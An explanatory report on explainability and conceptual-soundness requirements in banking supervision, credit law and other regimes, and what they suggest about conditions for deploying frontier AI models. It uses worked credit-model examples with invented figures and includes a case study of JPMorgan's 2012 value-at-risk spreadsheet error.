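# Explainability and Conceptual-Soundness Requirements in Existing Law as Precedents for AI Deployment Conditions

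## What it means for a law to require that a model be understood

Banks, employers, insurers, device makers and stock-market traders use computer models to make or guide decisions, and in many places the law attaches conditions to that use. Some concern understanding. A US lender that turns down an applicant must tell that person the main reasons, whether a loan officer or an algorithm made the decision. Federal supervisors expect a large US bank to be able to defend the design of the models it relies on. Other conditions don't require understanding. A device maker can win authorization by showing that its product performs well, and a trading firm must cap the orders that its algorithms send. These rules are the closest thing to a track record for a much more ambitious idea, that developers should release the most capable AI models only if people understand them.

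### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction, classification or generation. Legal definitions tend to be narrower. In April 2026, the three US federal bank regulators jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026; hereafter "the 2026 guidance"). It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them.

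A logistic regression, long a workhorse of credit scoring, shows what it is like to read a model. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lender fits one to its past loans and gets

log(p / (1 − p)) = −3 + 0.8m + 0.05d

where p is the probability that a borrower defaults, m is the number of payments the borrower missed in the past two years, and d is the borrower's debt as a percentage of income. An applicant with two missed payments and debts at 40 per cent of income scores −3 + 1.6 + 2 = 0.6, which corresponds to a default probability of about 65 per cent. If the lender refuses everyone at 50 per cent or above, it refuses this applicant, and anybody with the formula and a pocket calculator can work out why. Each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.8, or about 2.2, for every applicant alike. With debts below 28 per cent of income, the same person would have got the loan.

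Even simple models can be understood only up to a point. The coefficients in a credit-scoring formula show how it arrives at a score, but not why people default. When two inputs move together, the fitting procedure can split the weight between them almost arbitrarily. Size also limits understanding. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, counts decision trees among the inherently interpretable models because a reader can follow the branches. But it also cites research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes, so a tree with thousands of branches is interpretable in principle but not in practice.

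A neural network links many small formulas together. Each unit in a layer adds up weighted outputs from the layer before, applies a non-linear function to the sum and passes the result on. A network with a single unit and the right S-shaped function is a logistic regression. In a network with more layers, no single weight represents the effect of missed payments. That input feeds every unit of the first layer with a different weight, and later layers recombine the results. Because the functions are non-linear, the effect of one more missed payment depends on all the other inputs. It may raise one applicant's score sharply and barely change another's. Engineers can therefore inspect every weight and still be unable to explain the decision.

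Nobody chose those weights by hand, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people design the training procedure but do not specify what the network learns from it. Large language models, which generate text, can also have billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had 175 billion. These models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers.

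A model is opaque if people cannot in practice follow how it gets from inputs to output, even with full access to it. Opacity is therefore different from secrecy. A vendor can protect a logistic regression as a trade secret, but people can follow the model once they have the formula. A large language model remains opaque even when its weights are published; Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that its future behaviour, capabilities and limits are still hard to assess. Financial firms often face both problems at once. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited in the same paper, half of the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

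### Explaining an output and understanding the workings

People use the terms "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, such as why the model recommended accepting a credit application. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, such as how it arrived at that recommendation. On these definitions every interpretable model is explainable, since someone who can follow the computation can also give the reasons for the output. But an explainable model need not be interpretable, because a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model without anyone having followed the computation. Some methods, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, do this by scoring how much each input contributed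 to the output.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two terms the other way round. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk-management framework now under revision, explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it made that decision and what the output means to its user. US bank regulators have described explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which is close to what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call interpretability. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues uses "interpretability" for both ideas. A firm that promises a regulator an "explainable" model has therefore promised very little until they agree on a definition. This report follows the Financial Stability Institute's usage.

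Both properties come in degrees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that when a supervisor asks whether a model is explainable, the answer will often be "yes, to a certain extent", and that the threshold will depend on the context and the assessor's needs. This is awkward for lawyers, who must eventually decide whether a firm complied.

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify the internal representations and computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues use the term only for work that examines a network's internals and tests causal claims by intervening on them. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

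Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the set of models that qualify changes as the technology advances, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability and sets no fixed threshold for parameters or computing power.

### What a legal text can compel

The force of a requirement to understand a model depends on the kind of text that contains it. A statute is an act of a legislature that binds everyone within its scope, and courts and agencies enforce it with the fines, damages or prohibitions it provides. In American usage, a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under powers granted by a statute, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments. It also has the force of law. In the European Union, however, a regulation can itself be legislation. The General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act are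 both regulations of this kind, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted and which apply directly in every member state.

Supervisory guidance, such as a letter or bulletin, describes the practices an agency considers sound but creates no legal duty. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, bound itself to this principle in a 2021 rule, *Role of Supervisory Guidance*. Under the rule, OCC examiners may not criticize a bank for "violating" guidance, and the OCC will not bring an enforcement action on that ground. The petitioners who requested the rule also wanted examiners to issue formal criticisms only for breaches of law or demonstrably unsafe practices. The OCC and the other agencies involved declined, arguing that examiners should catch deficient practices before they become illegal or unsafe.

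A bank that ignores guidance still runs a risk. In their 2026 guidance, the regulators state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, but add in a footnote that they may act against violations of law, or "unsafe or unsound practices", that stem from poor management of model risk. Guidance is less permanent than a statute, though, which only an act of Congress can repeal. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a single bulletin, rescinded the agency's 2011 model-risk guidance, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a booklet of its examiners' handbook.

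Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members agree on definitions, test methods and procedures. Standards are voluntary unless a contract or law gives them effect. Sometimes a standard only supplies vocabulary, as when NIST took its definition of validation from an ISO standard on quality management. Under the EU AI Act, however, if a provider (the body that develops a system and places it on the market) follows a harmonized standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The "regulatory technical standards" in EU financial law are binding rules, despite their name.

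### Four questions for every regime

Rules this different can be compared by asking the same four questions about each: what triggers the duty, who must understand something, what they must understand, and what happens if they don't.

Whether a requirement applies may depend on the type of model, the size of the firm, the purpose of the system or its effect on a person. For example, US regulators aim their 2026 guidance on model risk mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and exclude generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content, or that carry out tasks on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore does not cover some of the most opaque models a bank can buy.

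A law may require understanding of a model's design, its limits, its general tendencies or one particular output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe how a model behaves overall and matter most to developers, validators and regulators, from local ones, which identify the inputs behind a single result and matter most to the customer. An explanation that meets one need can be useless for the other. For example, a chart of average effects across a million loans does not tell a borrower why their own application was refused.

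Who must understand the model matters just as much. A bank's validator can follow material that nearly every borrower would find too difficult, yet Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that most existing requirements don't distinguish between audiences. They suggest that a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision, may serve laypeople better than a technical account. The 28 per cent debt figure in the credit example above is an explanation of this kind. Understanding also does little good if the person who has it lacks influence, so the 2026 guidance describes the ideal critic of a model as expert, independent and senior enough to have it changed.

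The consequences of not understanding a model vary widely. Under the standards of the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, a firm must not treat a third-party model as fit for purpose if it does not fully understand the model. American regulators are less strict. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before it has finished validating it, provided that the bank pays closer attention to the model's limitations and applies suitable compensating controls, such as restrictions on use or closer monitoring.

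The regimes also differ in the kind of evidence or safeguard that they require before or during use:

| What the rules require | Main examples | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| A design rationale | US bank supervision | Documents and tests that defend the model's design, assumptions and data (its conceptual soundness) |
| Reasons for single decisions | US credit law; EU data protection law and AI Act | An account of why this person got this result |
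| Information for users | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Instructions that help the organization using the system to read its output correctly |
| Performance evidence | US medical device law | Test results, sometimes from clinical studies |
| Technical limits | US and EU rules on algorithmic trading | Caps on orders and a means of stopping the algorithm |
| Outcome audits | New York City's law on hiring tools; Colorado's law on insurers' algorithms | Checks on whether results differ between groups of people |

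A law that requires a design rationale, reasons for decisions or information for users presupposes that somebody understands something about the model, though seldom its inner workings. A model that nobody understands can still be allowed into use if the law requires only performance evidence, technical limits or outcome audits. Most regimes combine both kinds of requirement. Bank supervisors, for example, examine a model's design and also compare its outputs with what later happened.

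### Whether frontier models should have to be understood

The question behind the comparison is whether a developer should deploy a frontier model only if people understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that no one can properly justify a decision to deploy such a model, or not to, without sufficient understanding. The understanding they call for extends beyond the inside of a network to the decision, the decision-maker's framing of it, the system in its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. The decision-maker would have to demonstrate an understanding of each, for example by predicting what the system will do or by challenging the safety argument. The proposal is at an early stage. They worked it through for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent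 to write its product code, and devised tests for the decision-maker, but have not yet tried the tests on anyone.

One argument against requiring that a model be understood is that people rely on many things whose workings they cannot follow, so long as they can check the results. A hospital also could not learn from even a perfect account of a network's computations whether its staff monitor the system or who is responsible for its mistakes. Barez and colleagues consider it largely untested whether mechanistic understanding makes AI systems safer.

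Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most initiatives to manage the risks of frontier models were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices legal requirements. A legislature that wanted to require understanding as well would first have to define the term. If it meant interpretability in the strict sense, the law would probably keep every current frontier model off the market, because no one can yet fully explain how such a model works. A looser definition might accept a file of design documents and test results, but then a developer could comply without anyone learning more about the model.

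## How banks test whether a model is conceptually sound

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) (hereafter "the 2011 guidance") was for fifteen years the main American text on how well a bank should understand its models. When the agencies issued it in April 2011, banks were already using models to approve loans, value securities and calculate how much capital they needed. Earlier guidance had focused on validation, which means checking whether a model performs as intended. The 2011 guidance also set out how a bank should build and use its models, and who should be responsible for them.

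Their definition of a model was close to the one in the 2026 guidance, except that the quantitative method did not have to be complex. The inputs could even be a loan officer's opinions, as long as the output was a number. The definition also covered the reports that present the estimates to managers, so a bank could have a model problem even when every calculation was correct, if the report led managers to misread the result.

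The agencies thought a model could do damage in two main ways. It could contain errors, or people could use a good model for the wrong purpose. For example, a model that predicts defaults well among salaried homeowners may be useless for small firms. A model therefore had to be sound for a particular use, and developers had to start by clearly stating its purpose.

### Who could challenge a model

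The guiding principle was effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve and OCC described as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The agencies said this depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

The agencies valued independence because reviewers have better incentives when they have no stake in the model's approval. Validators generally were not supposed to be people who had built the model or would use it, and banks could tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. But developers could run some of the tests if an independent person critically reviewed their work and did further testing. Validators also needed to understand both the business and the mathematics.

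A validation team's influence is harder to document than its reporting line or its members' statistics degrees. The agencies counted job titles and formal authority, but they also suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validation had led the bank to change a model or its use. A team that had never prompted such a change would have struggled to show its influence, even if its reports were good.

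Users can challenge a model too, and they often know where it goes wrong. But the agencies warned that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a trader will probably complain about a model that overstates the risk of a position, but may never mention one that understates it.

### What the validator examined

Validation had three parts: an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis. Evaluating conceptual soundness meant assessing the model's design and construction. A validator began with the developers' documents, which had to be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operated, its limits, and its key assumptions. This was the closest the 2011 guidance came to requiring interpretability. The validator then tested the developers' claims.

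In a credit model, the validator first asked why the chosen method should predict default, and whether published research and sound industry practice supported it. The validator then examined the variables. If the developers had used the average income of a postcode because they lacked the applicant's own, they had to identify the substitute and justify it. The data had to resemble the loans the bank meant to make. Five years of records from a boom contain little information about how borrowers behave in a recession. Where the developers had relied on judgment, such as by raising every estimate for one region, the validator checked that they had done so systematically and written down their reasons.

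The Federal Reserve and OCC also expected banks to compare a model with alternative theories and approaches. Without this comparison, a validator can tell that the model is defensible but not whether a simpler one would have done as well.

Sensitivity analysis and stress testing completed the evaluation. In sensitivity analysis, the validator makes small changes to inputs or parameters and checks that the output stays within an expected range. A large jump after a small change can indicate instability. The agencies also recommended changing several inputs at once, because this can expose unexpected interactions. In a stress test, the validator tries a wide range of values, including extreme ones, to find where the model stops being reliable. Neither test requires anyone to examine the model's inner workings, but someone must have a view of how the output should behave.

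### Two credit models compared

Suppose that a bank wants to replace a logistic credit model with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, each trained to correct errors that the earlier trees left. All the figures in this example are invented. For an applicant whose other details stay the same, the logistic model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = −0.5 − 0.04y

where p is again the probability of default and y is annual income in thousands of dollars. The two models, and a third version that the bank builds later, give these estimates:

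| Annual income | Logistic model | Boosted trees | Boosted trees with a monotonicity constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 15.4% | 16% | 16% |
| $40,000 | 10.9% | 10% | 10% |
| $50,000 | 7.6% | 7% | 7.5% |
| $60,000 | 5.2% | 9% | 7.5% |
| $70,000 | 3.6% | 4% | 4% |

The logistic model's coefficient on income is −0.04, so its estimate of risk falls whenever income rises. The boosted trees have no single coefficient for income, so the validator takes 1,000 real applications and raises the income on each in steps of $1,000, leaving everything else unchanged. For most of them, estimated risk goes up between $50,000 and $60,000. If the bank refuses everyone whose estimated risk is above 8 per cent, it could lend to an applicant earning $50,000 but turn down the same person at $60,000.

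The 2011 guidance did not require estimated risk to fall as income rises, but most lenders would not expect this result, so the validator asks the developers to explain it, starting with the loan records behind it. Of 2,000 past borrowers with incomes near $50,000, 140 defaulted, or 7 per cent. Of only 400 borrowers with incomes near $60,000, 36 defaulted, or 9 per cent. The gap is two percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone could easily have produced it. The validator also asks whether the higher default rate near $60,000 reappears in loans from a later year, which the developers did not use to build the model.

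It may be real, perhaps because many borrowers in that band are self-employed and their incomes vary from year to year. In that case income is a proxy for type of employment, which the model lacks, and the better remedy is to add a variable for it.

If the bump is noise, the developers can retrain the trees under a monotonicity constraint. Each tree divides borrowers into groups, such as those earning above and below $55,000. Under the constraint, the training algorithm rejects any division by income that would give higher earners a higher estimated risk than otherwise identical lower earners, and it prevents later divisions from reversing the order. No single tree can then raise estimated risk as income rises, so the sum of the trees cannot either. In the table, the constrained model gives 7.5 per cent at both $50,000 and $60,000, and the bank would lend to both applicants. The developers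 must still check how much accuracy the model has lost. The constraint also controls only the direction of income's effect, and the several hundred trees remain as hard to follow as before.

When tests showed that a model might be inaccurate or unstable, the Federal Reserve and OCC expected managers to consider changing some of its properties, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach. The bank in the example could also send applicants in the doubtful band to a loan officer, or keep the logistic model.

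The logistic model has weaknesses too, which show at extreme incomes. It estimates a 38 per cent risk of default at an income of zero, which means that a person with no income is more likely than not to repay. At $200,000 the estimate is about one in 5,000, which is implausibly low. The boosted trees' estimate stops changing above the highest income at which any tree divides borrowers, so someone earning $1 million gets the same estimate as someone just above that threshold. The validator would recommend using each model only within a specified range of incomes.

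### Monitoring and outcomes

A model that passes these tests can still fail once the bank starts using it. Ongoing monitoring, the second part of validation, included process verification, which meant checking that the data feeds were accurate, that the computer code was correct and that only approved people could change it. The Federal Reserve and OCC singled out spreadsheets and other user-built tools as "particularly prone to model risk".

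Banks were also expected to compare a model's output with that of other models, and to record how often staff overrode it. If loan officers keep reversing a model's decisions and turn out to be right, the model probably needs revision. Two models may agree because they share the same flawed data or assumption, and the agencies warned against taking too much comfort from agreement between models.

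Outcomes analysis, the third part, compares what the model predicted with what later happened. One common form is back-testing, which makes this comparison over a period not used to build the model. The agencies' example was value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a trading desk has a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 99 per cent level, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. Ten such days in a year would be strong evidence against the model. Clusters of such days would also be a warning, even if the total is right, because they suggest that the model adjusts too slowly when markets change.

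A bank needs to study a model's design as well as its results, mainly because the results can take years to arrive. A lender may not know for a long time whether it judged a 30-year mortgage well, and several good years may hide a model's failure to account for a bad one. For models with long horizons, the agencies wanted early-warning measures and tests over shorter periods, but only as additions to full back-testing. Until the results come in, the case for such a model rests largely on its design.

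### When a model failed, or nobody could test it

Under the 2011 guidance, if validation uncovered significant deficiencies in a model, the bank was either to resolve them before using the model or to use it only "under very tight constraints". If no repair within the model's framework could remove the deficiencies, the bank was to reject the model.

The Federal Reserve and OCC were, on paper, more lenient when a bank couldn't validate a model, for lack of data or because of "other limitations", than when the model failed validation. This is common with new products, which have no history of defaults to test against. The bank could still use the model if it documented the gap, told users and senior managers about it and compensated for the uncertainty with other controls, such as capping the amount it lent based on the model, requiring a second opinion or holding extra capital. To prevent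 abuse, the agencies asked for deadlines and limits on use whenever staff granted a temporary exception from the normal validation procedures.

They also distrusted caution as a substitute for knowledge, so banks had to define and measure any conservatism they claimed. Planning for the worst 1 per cent of the losses its model predicts may not make a bank safe, because if the model has the whole range of losses wrong, that worst 1 per cent may be quite mild.

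A bank might never see the code of a model it bought from an outside vendor, but the agencies applied the same principles to vendor models as to in-house ones. The bank was to obtain evidence from the vendor about the model's design, intended use, test results and limitations, and to find out whether the data behind it was representative of the bank's own customers. It then had to validate its own use of the model, including any settings it had customized. If the vendor withheld the code, the bank could rely more heavily on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models, and it had to keep checking the model against the bank's own results.

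By 2011 the agencies had accepted that a bank could use a model whose workings it could not inspect, if it tested the model's behaviour thoroughly enough. This concession was for models whose workings the vendor kept secret, rather than models no one could explain. Someone at the vendor could presumably read the model and explain it, and the bank was entitled to expect that explanation. The agencies also wanted the bank to keep as much knowledge of the product in-house as possible, in case the vendor went out of business, and to have a plan for working without the product.

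### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

About a year after the agencies issued the guidance, JPMorgan Chase, one of the largest American banks, ran into trouble with a VaR model, the kind of model the agencies had used to explain back-testing. The bank's chief investment office held a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers default. According to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, the bank disclosed on 10 May 2012 that the portfolio had lost approximately $2 billion since the start of the second quarter. The losses grew over the following months. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) put them at $6 billion and reported that the bank, in its own inquiry, partly blamed a spreadsheet formula that had lowered the office's VaR.

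The spreadsheet was part of a new VaR model that the office had adopted. One step calculated the relative change in hazard rates (the rates at which borrowers are expected to default). The spreadsheet subtracted the old rate from the new one, then divided the difference by the sum of the two rates, when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. The sum is twice the average, so every change came out at half its proper size. If a rate rose from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, the spreadsheet gave a relative change of 4.8 per cent (0.2 / 4.2) instead of 9.5 per cent (0.2 / 2.1). The same mistake affected the estimates of correlation, which describe how far prices move together. The error would halve the VaR of a simple position whose value moves in step with hazard rates. Its effect on a large portfolio of offsetting positions is harder to work out.

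The people who worked with the model were badly placed to catch this. The new model gave the traders more favourable results than the old one, so they had little reason to question it. An employee who used the model reported to its creator. When an error was found, staff treated it as a one-off.

The Federal Reserve and OCC had addressed each of these failures in their 2011 guidance. They warned about spreadsheets, users who accept convenient results, and critics who depend on the people they are supposed to criticize. They also recommended that a bank changing a model test the old and new versions side by side against actual results, and reconsider the change if the new one did no better. Such a test can expose a large error quickly. If a desk's true VaR at the 99 per cent level is $100 million, its model reports $50 million and its daily results follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed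 the reported figure on about one trading day in eight. A month or two of results would normally be enough to reveal the problem.

On this evidence, the guidance was mostly sound, but the bank failed to follow it. The episode still exposes a weakness in the agencies' approach. They let each bank organize its own challenge, with rigour matched to the size and complexity of its business, and the bank's own employees judged whether the challenge was good enough. A bank with weak controls is also likely to judge them poorly.

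An evaluation of conceptual soundness can also easily miss this kind of error. Measuring relative changes against an average is a reasonable method, so a validator who read only a description of it would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was in a spreadsheet formula that anyone with access could have read and checked with basic arithmetic. Transparency did not help, because nobody who looked at the formula noticed the mistake in time.

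The loss came from the position the traders built, and a correct VaR would not have made that position profitable. Because the formula was wrong, the bank missed a warning, but it is hard to know whether its managers would have heeded it.

### How guidance without legal force changed what banks did

The 2011 guidance was not law, but banks had good reason to take it seriously because supervisory staff, as well as banks, were meant to use it to assess how well a bank managed the risk from its models. The letter that introduced it, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), went to the officers in charge of supervision and the examination staff at each regional Federal Reserve Bank.

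Guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC gave examiners a list of things to ask for. It called for an inventory of every model in use, under development or recently retired, with the names of the people responsible and the dates of completed and planned validations. An examiner could pick a model from the inventory, read its validation report, and check whether the bank had acted on the findings. If the report was missing, or if its author reported to the model's developer, the examiner could record a deficiency for management to correct. Such criticisms can count against a bank's supervisory rating, and most banks would rather hire validators than dispute whether guidance that says "should" is binding.

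Some of the duties were also legally binding in their own right. US capital rules let certain large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they had to hold, but explicitly required them to validate those models. The 2011 guidance described what good validation looked like.

That arrangement lasted until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and the other regulators replaced the 2011 text with new guidance and stopped criticizing banks for non-compliance alone. Outsiders cannot easily measure what examiners achieved between 2011 and 2026 because US agencies keep examination reports confidential. There is no public count of the models that banks repaired, restricted or abandoned because an examiner objected.

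## How bank supervisors treated opaque machine-learning models

In January 2001, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, proposed letting banks use their own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital to hold against loans. A bank would estimate each borrower's probability of default and would generally have to hold more capital if the estimate was higher. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains when its model understates risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote the Committee's warning that "a 'black box' that is not well understood by bank personnel" gives no confidence in the ratings or the estimates.

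Twenty years later, the OCC took a softer approach. Its 2021 handbook on model risk, which extended the 2011 guidance to AI, defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand what an AI system decides and how. If a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, someone had to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC also wanted examiners to assess whether banks considered explainability when rating a model's risk. Under this approach, a bank could more easily defend an opaque model for sorting customers' emails than one for setting its reserves for bad loans.

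The OCC's question is more practical but leaves more room for disagreement, because a bank and its examiner can agree on how much the staff understand but not on whether that is enough.

### Rules in other countries

Supervisors elsewhere disagreed about what should happen when a bank doesn't understand its model. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates was among the strictest. In 2022 it issued a rule against third-party models that a firm does not fully understand. Read literally, the rule excludes every large language model a bank might buy, because even the vendors do not fully understand these models.

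In a 2023 draft of its Guideline E-23, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) expected validation to ensure that the relevant stakeholders could understand a model. It also said that it should be possible to explain how an AI model arrived at an outcome. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that deep neural networks could meet this requirement if supervisors interpreted it strictly.

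In its 2023 principles (SS1/23), the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, lists a lack of explainability among the factors that make a model complex. Complexity raises a model's risk rating, and a bank using the model must then examine it more often and more thoroughly. Japan's Financial Services Agency is more lenient about vendor models and accepts that a bank may have to validate them using the best information available.

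The Swiss regulator, FINMA, examined explainability in greater depth when a firm had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. In those cases it wanted to know what drove the model's results and how the model behaved under different conditions, so it could judge whether the results were plausible and robust.

### Machine learning in capital models

The Basel Committee's 2001 warning was about capital models, and machine learning has been used in those too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank that has used machine learning to calculate its regulatory capital for credit risk. They also report that some authorities now implicitly allow such uses or openly recognize them. The Intesa example does not establish that a supervisor accepted a model nobody could understand, because machine learning includes small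 decision trees as well as deep neural networks.

In 2024, the Dutch central bank and markets regulator also pointed out that capital rules require a model's estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", but AI sometimes produces counterintuitive estimates that turn out to be more accurate. If the bump at $60,000 in the earlier credit example was real, a supervisor who insisted on intuitive results would have made the boosted trees less accurate.

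The Basel Committee also limited banks' internal models without requiring anyone to explain them. Its 2017 reforms, part of Basel III, removed the most advanced modelling options for certain kinds of risk and introduced floors for models' inputs and outputs. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets (assets scaled by their riskiness) under the regulators' standard method, but $60 billion under its own model. With a hypothetical output floor of 70 per cent, the bank must count $70 billion. If it must hold 8 per cent of that as capital, it needs $5.6 billion instead of $4.8 billion.

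The floor limits the damage from a model that underestimates risk, whether or not anyone understands the model. It also penalizes a bank whose loans are as safe as its model estimates.

In the 2024 UK survey, half of firms said they only partly understood their AI. The true share may be higher, because firms have some reason to overstate their understanding when reporting to their own regulators. But the figure covers AI of all kinds, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that most financial firms use AI mainly to make internal work more productive and are cautious about using it for critical decisions.

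### Waivers for models that perform better

Supervisors usually ask banks to rate their models by risk and to apply the most demanding checks to the riskiest. A model's opacity and its importance both raise its rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out the irony that banks must therefore give the fullest explanations for the models that are hardest to explain.

Supervisors can reasonably ask for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm, but problems arise when they accept only one kind and the bank cannot produce it for its model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore suggest combining explanations with performance tests and safeguards. They would start by requiring inherently explainable models for critical decisions, or at least sufficiently informative post-hoc explanations of opaque ones. One method may not give everyone the information they need, so a bank might have to use several.

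A bank that wanted a complex model would also have to justify choosing it over a simpler one and show how much better it performs in a range of scenarios with very different inputs. This idea builds on a 2023 report by the European Banking Authority, which asked banks to avoid unnecessary complexity.

To see why the range matters, suppose that a bank tests its logistic model and its boosted trees on two sets of 10,000 past loans. In each test, it counts how many eventual defaulters it would have turned away by refusing the riskiest tenth of applicants. The figures are invented:

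| Test data | Borrowers who defaulted | Defaulters refused by the logistic model | Defaulters refused by the boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans from ordinary years | 500 | 200 | 240 |
| Loans from a recession | 1,000 | 350 | 300 |

The first row is good evidence for using the trees, but the second weakens that case because the trees do worse when mistakes would harm the bank most. OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, have also cautioned that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones. When a complex model doesn't predict better, the bank has no reason to give up the interpretable one.

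Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let supervisors grant a waiver for a complex model that did not fully meet their explainability standards if it were "unambiguously and significantly better". The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was. The bank would then have to test frequently whether the model's results were stable and repeatable, sometimes with outside help. For example, it could retrain the trees on several random samples of the same loan records and score the same applicants with each version. If 8 per cent of applicants get a loan from one version but not from another, whether they get a loan depends partly on which records were sampled.

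They also propose closer monitoring of outputs, better data governance, human oversight and circuit breakers, which automatically stop a model in extreme or unexpected conditions. For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as it found a relevant flaw. In practice it would need a replacement, because a lender that switches off its credit model still has applications to decide. It might keep its old logistic model running for this purpose.

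A supervisor could tighten limits on opaque capital models by allowing them only for certain risks and exposures, or by raising the output floor. In the earlier example, raising the floor from 70 to 85 per cent would make the bank count $85 billion of risk-weighted assets. This would reduce both the bank's gain from using its own model and its loss if the model was wrong.

The condition that the shortfall be limited is the weakest part of the plan. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves note that there are no universally accepted measures of whether an explanation is correct or complete, so a supervisor would struggle to tell a small shortfall from a large one. Evidence of better performance can also take years to arrive, as with a 30-year mortgage. Waivers would therefore work best for tasks such as fraud detection, where a bank often learns within weeks whether the model was right.

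As a more cautious option, international insurance supervisors have suggested using a complex model only to challenge or fine-tune a traditional one. The firm can then learn from the opaque model without using it to make the decision.

### How the American guidance changed in 2026

When the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, they also allowed for opaque models, but without requiring superior performance. They wrote that evaluating a model's theoretical construction "may be important for some models", while interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others.

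The training algorithm for boosted trees divides borrowers using patterns in past loans, so a validator who asks for the economic theory behind a particular division will usually learn very little. The validator can learn more by comparing the trees with a logistic model. In 2011, the agencies let banks rely more heavily on such comparisons when a vendor kept its code secret. In 2026, they extended this approach to models that are hard to evaluate even when the bank has the code.

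The supervisors did not define "interpretability measures". A validator could take the phrase to mean a study of how the model works, or just post-hoc scores for its inputs, which may not reflect how the model reached its output.

The agencies loosened other parts of the text too:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Validators examine the theory and compare it with alternatives | Interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than a review of theory |
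| Documentation | Detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates | "Adequate", with no test of what a newcomer could understand |
| Validators | Generally people who neither built the model nor will use it | The rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organizational structure |
| Poor results | Fix significant deficiencies, restrict the model tightly or reject it | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model |
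| List of models | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is common industry practice |
| Failure to follow the guidance | Examiners could record a deficiency | No supervisory criticism on that ground alone |

They also kept much of the earlier approach. Complexity still raises a model's inherent risk, and validation still generally comes before first use. People who challenge a model need enough independence to be objective. A bank that buys a model should understand its design, data and conceptual soundness, even if the vendor withholds the code.

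The last row of the table probably matters most. An examiner who finds that nobody at a bank understands an important model now has to show a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, and that is harder to show while the model is still making money.

### Generative and agentic AI

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, so it covers a boosted-tree model that scores a loan application but not a large language model that reads the same application and recommends a refusal. They told banks to use their own risk-management and governance practices to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, took the same position in a speech on 1 May. But Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) notes that she also called for an assessment of whether existing guidance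 on AI was "fit for the future".

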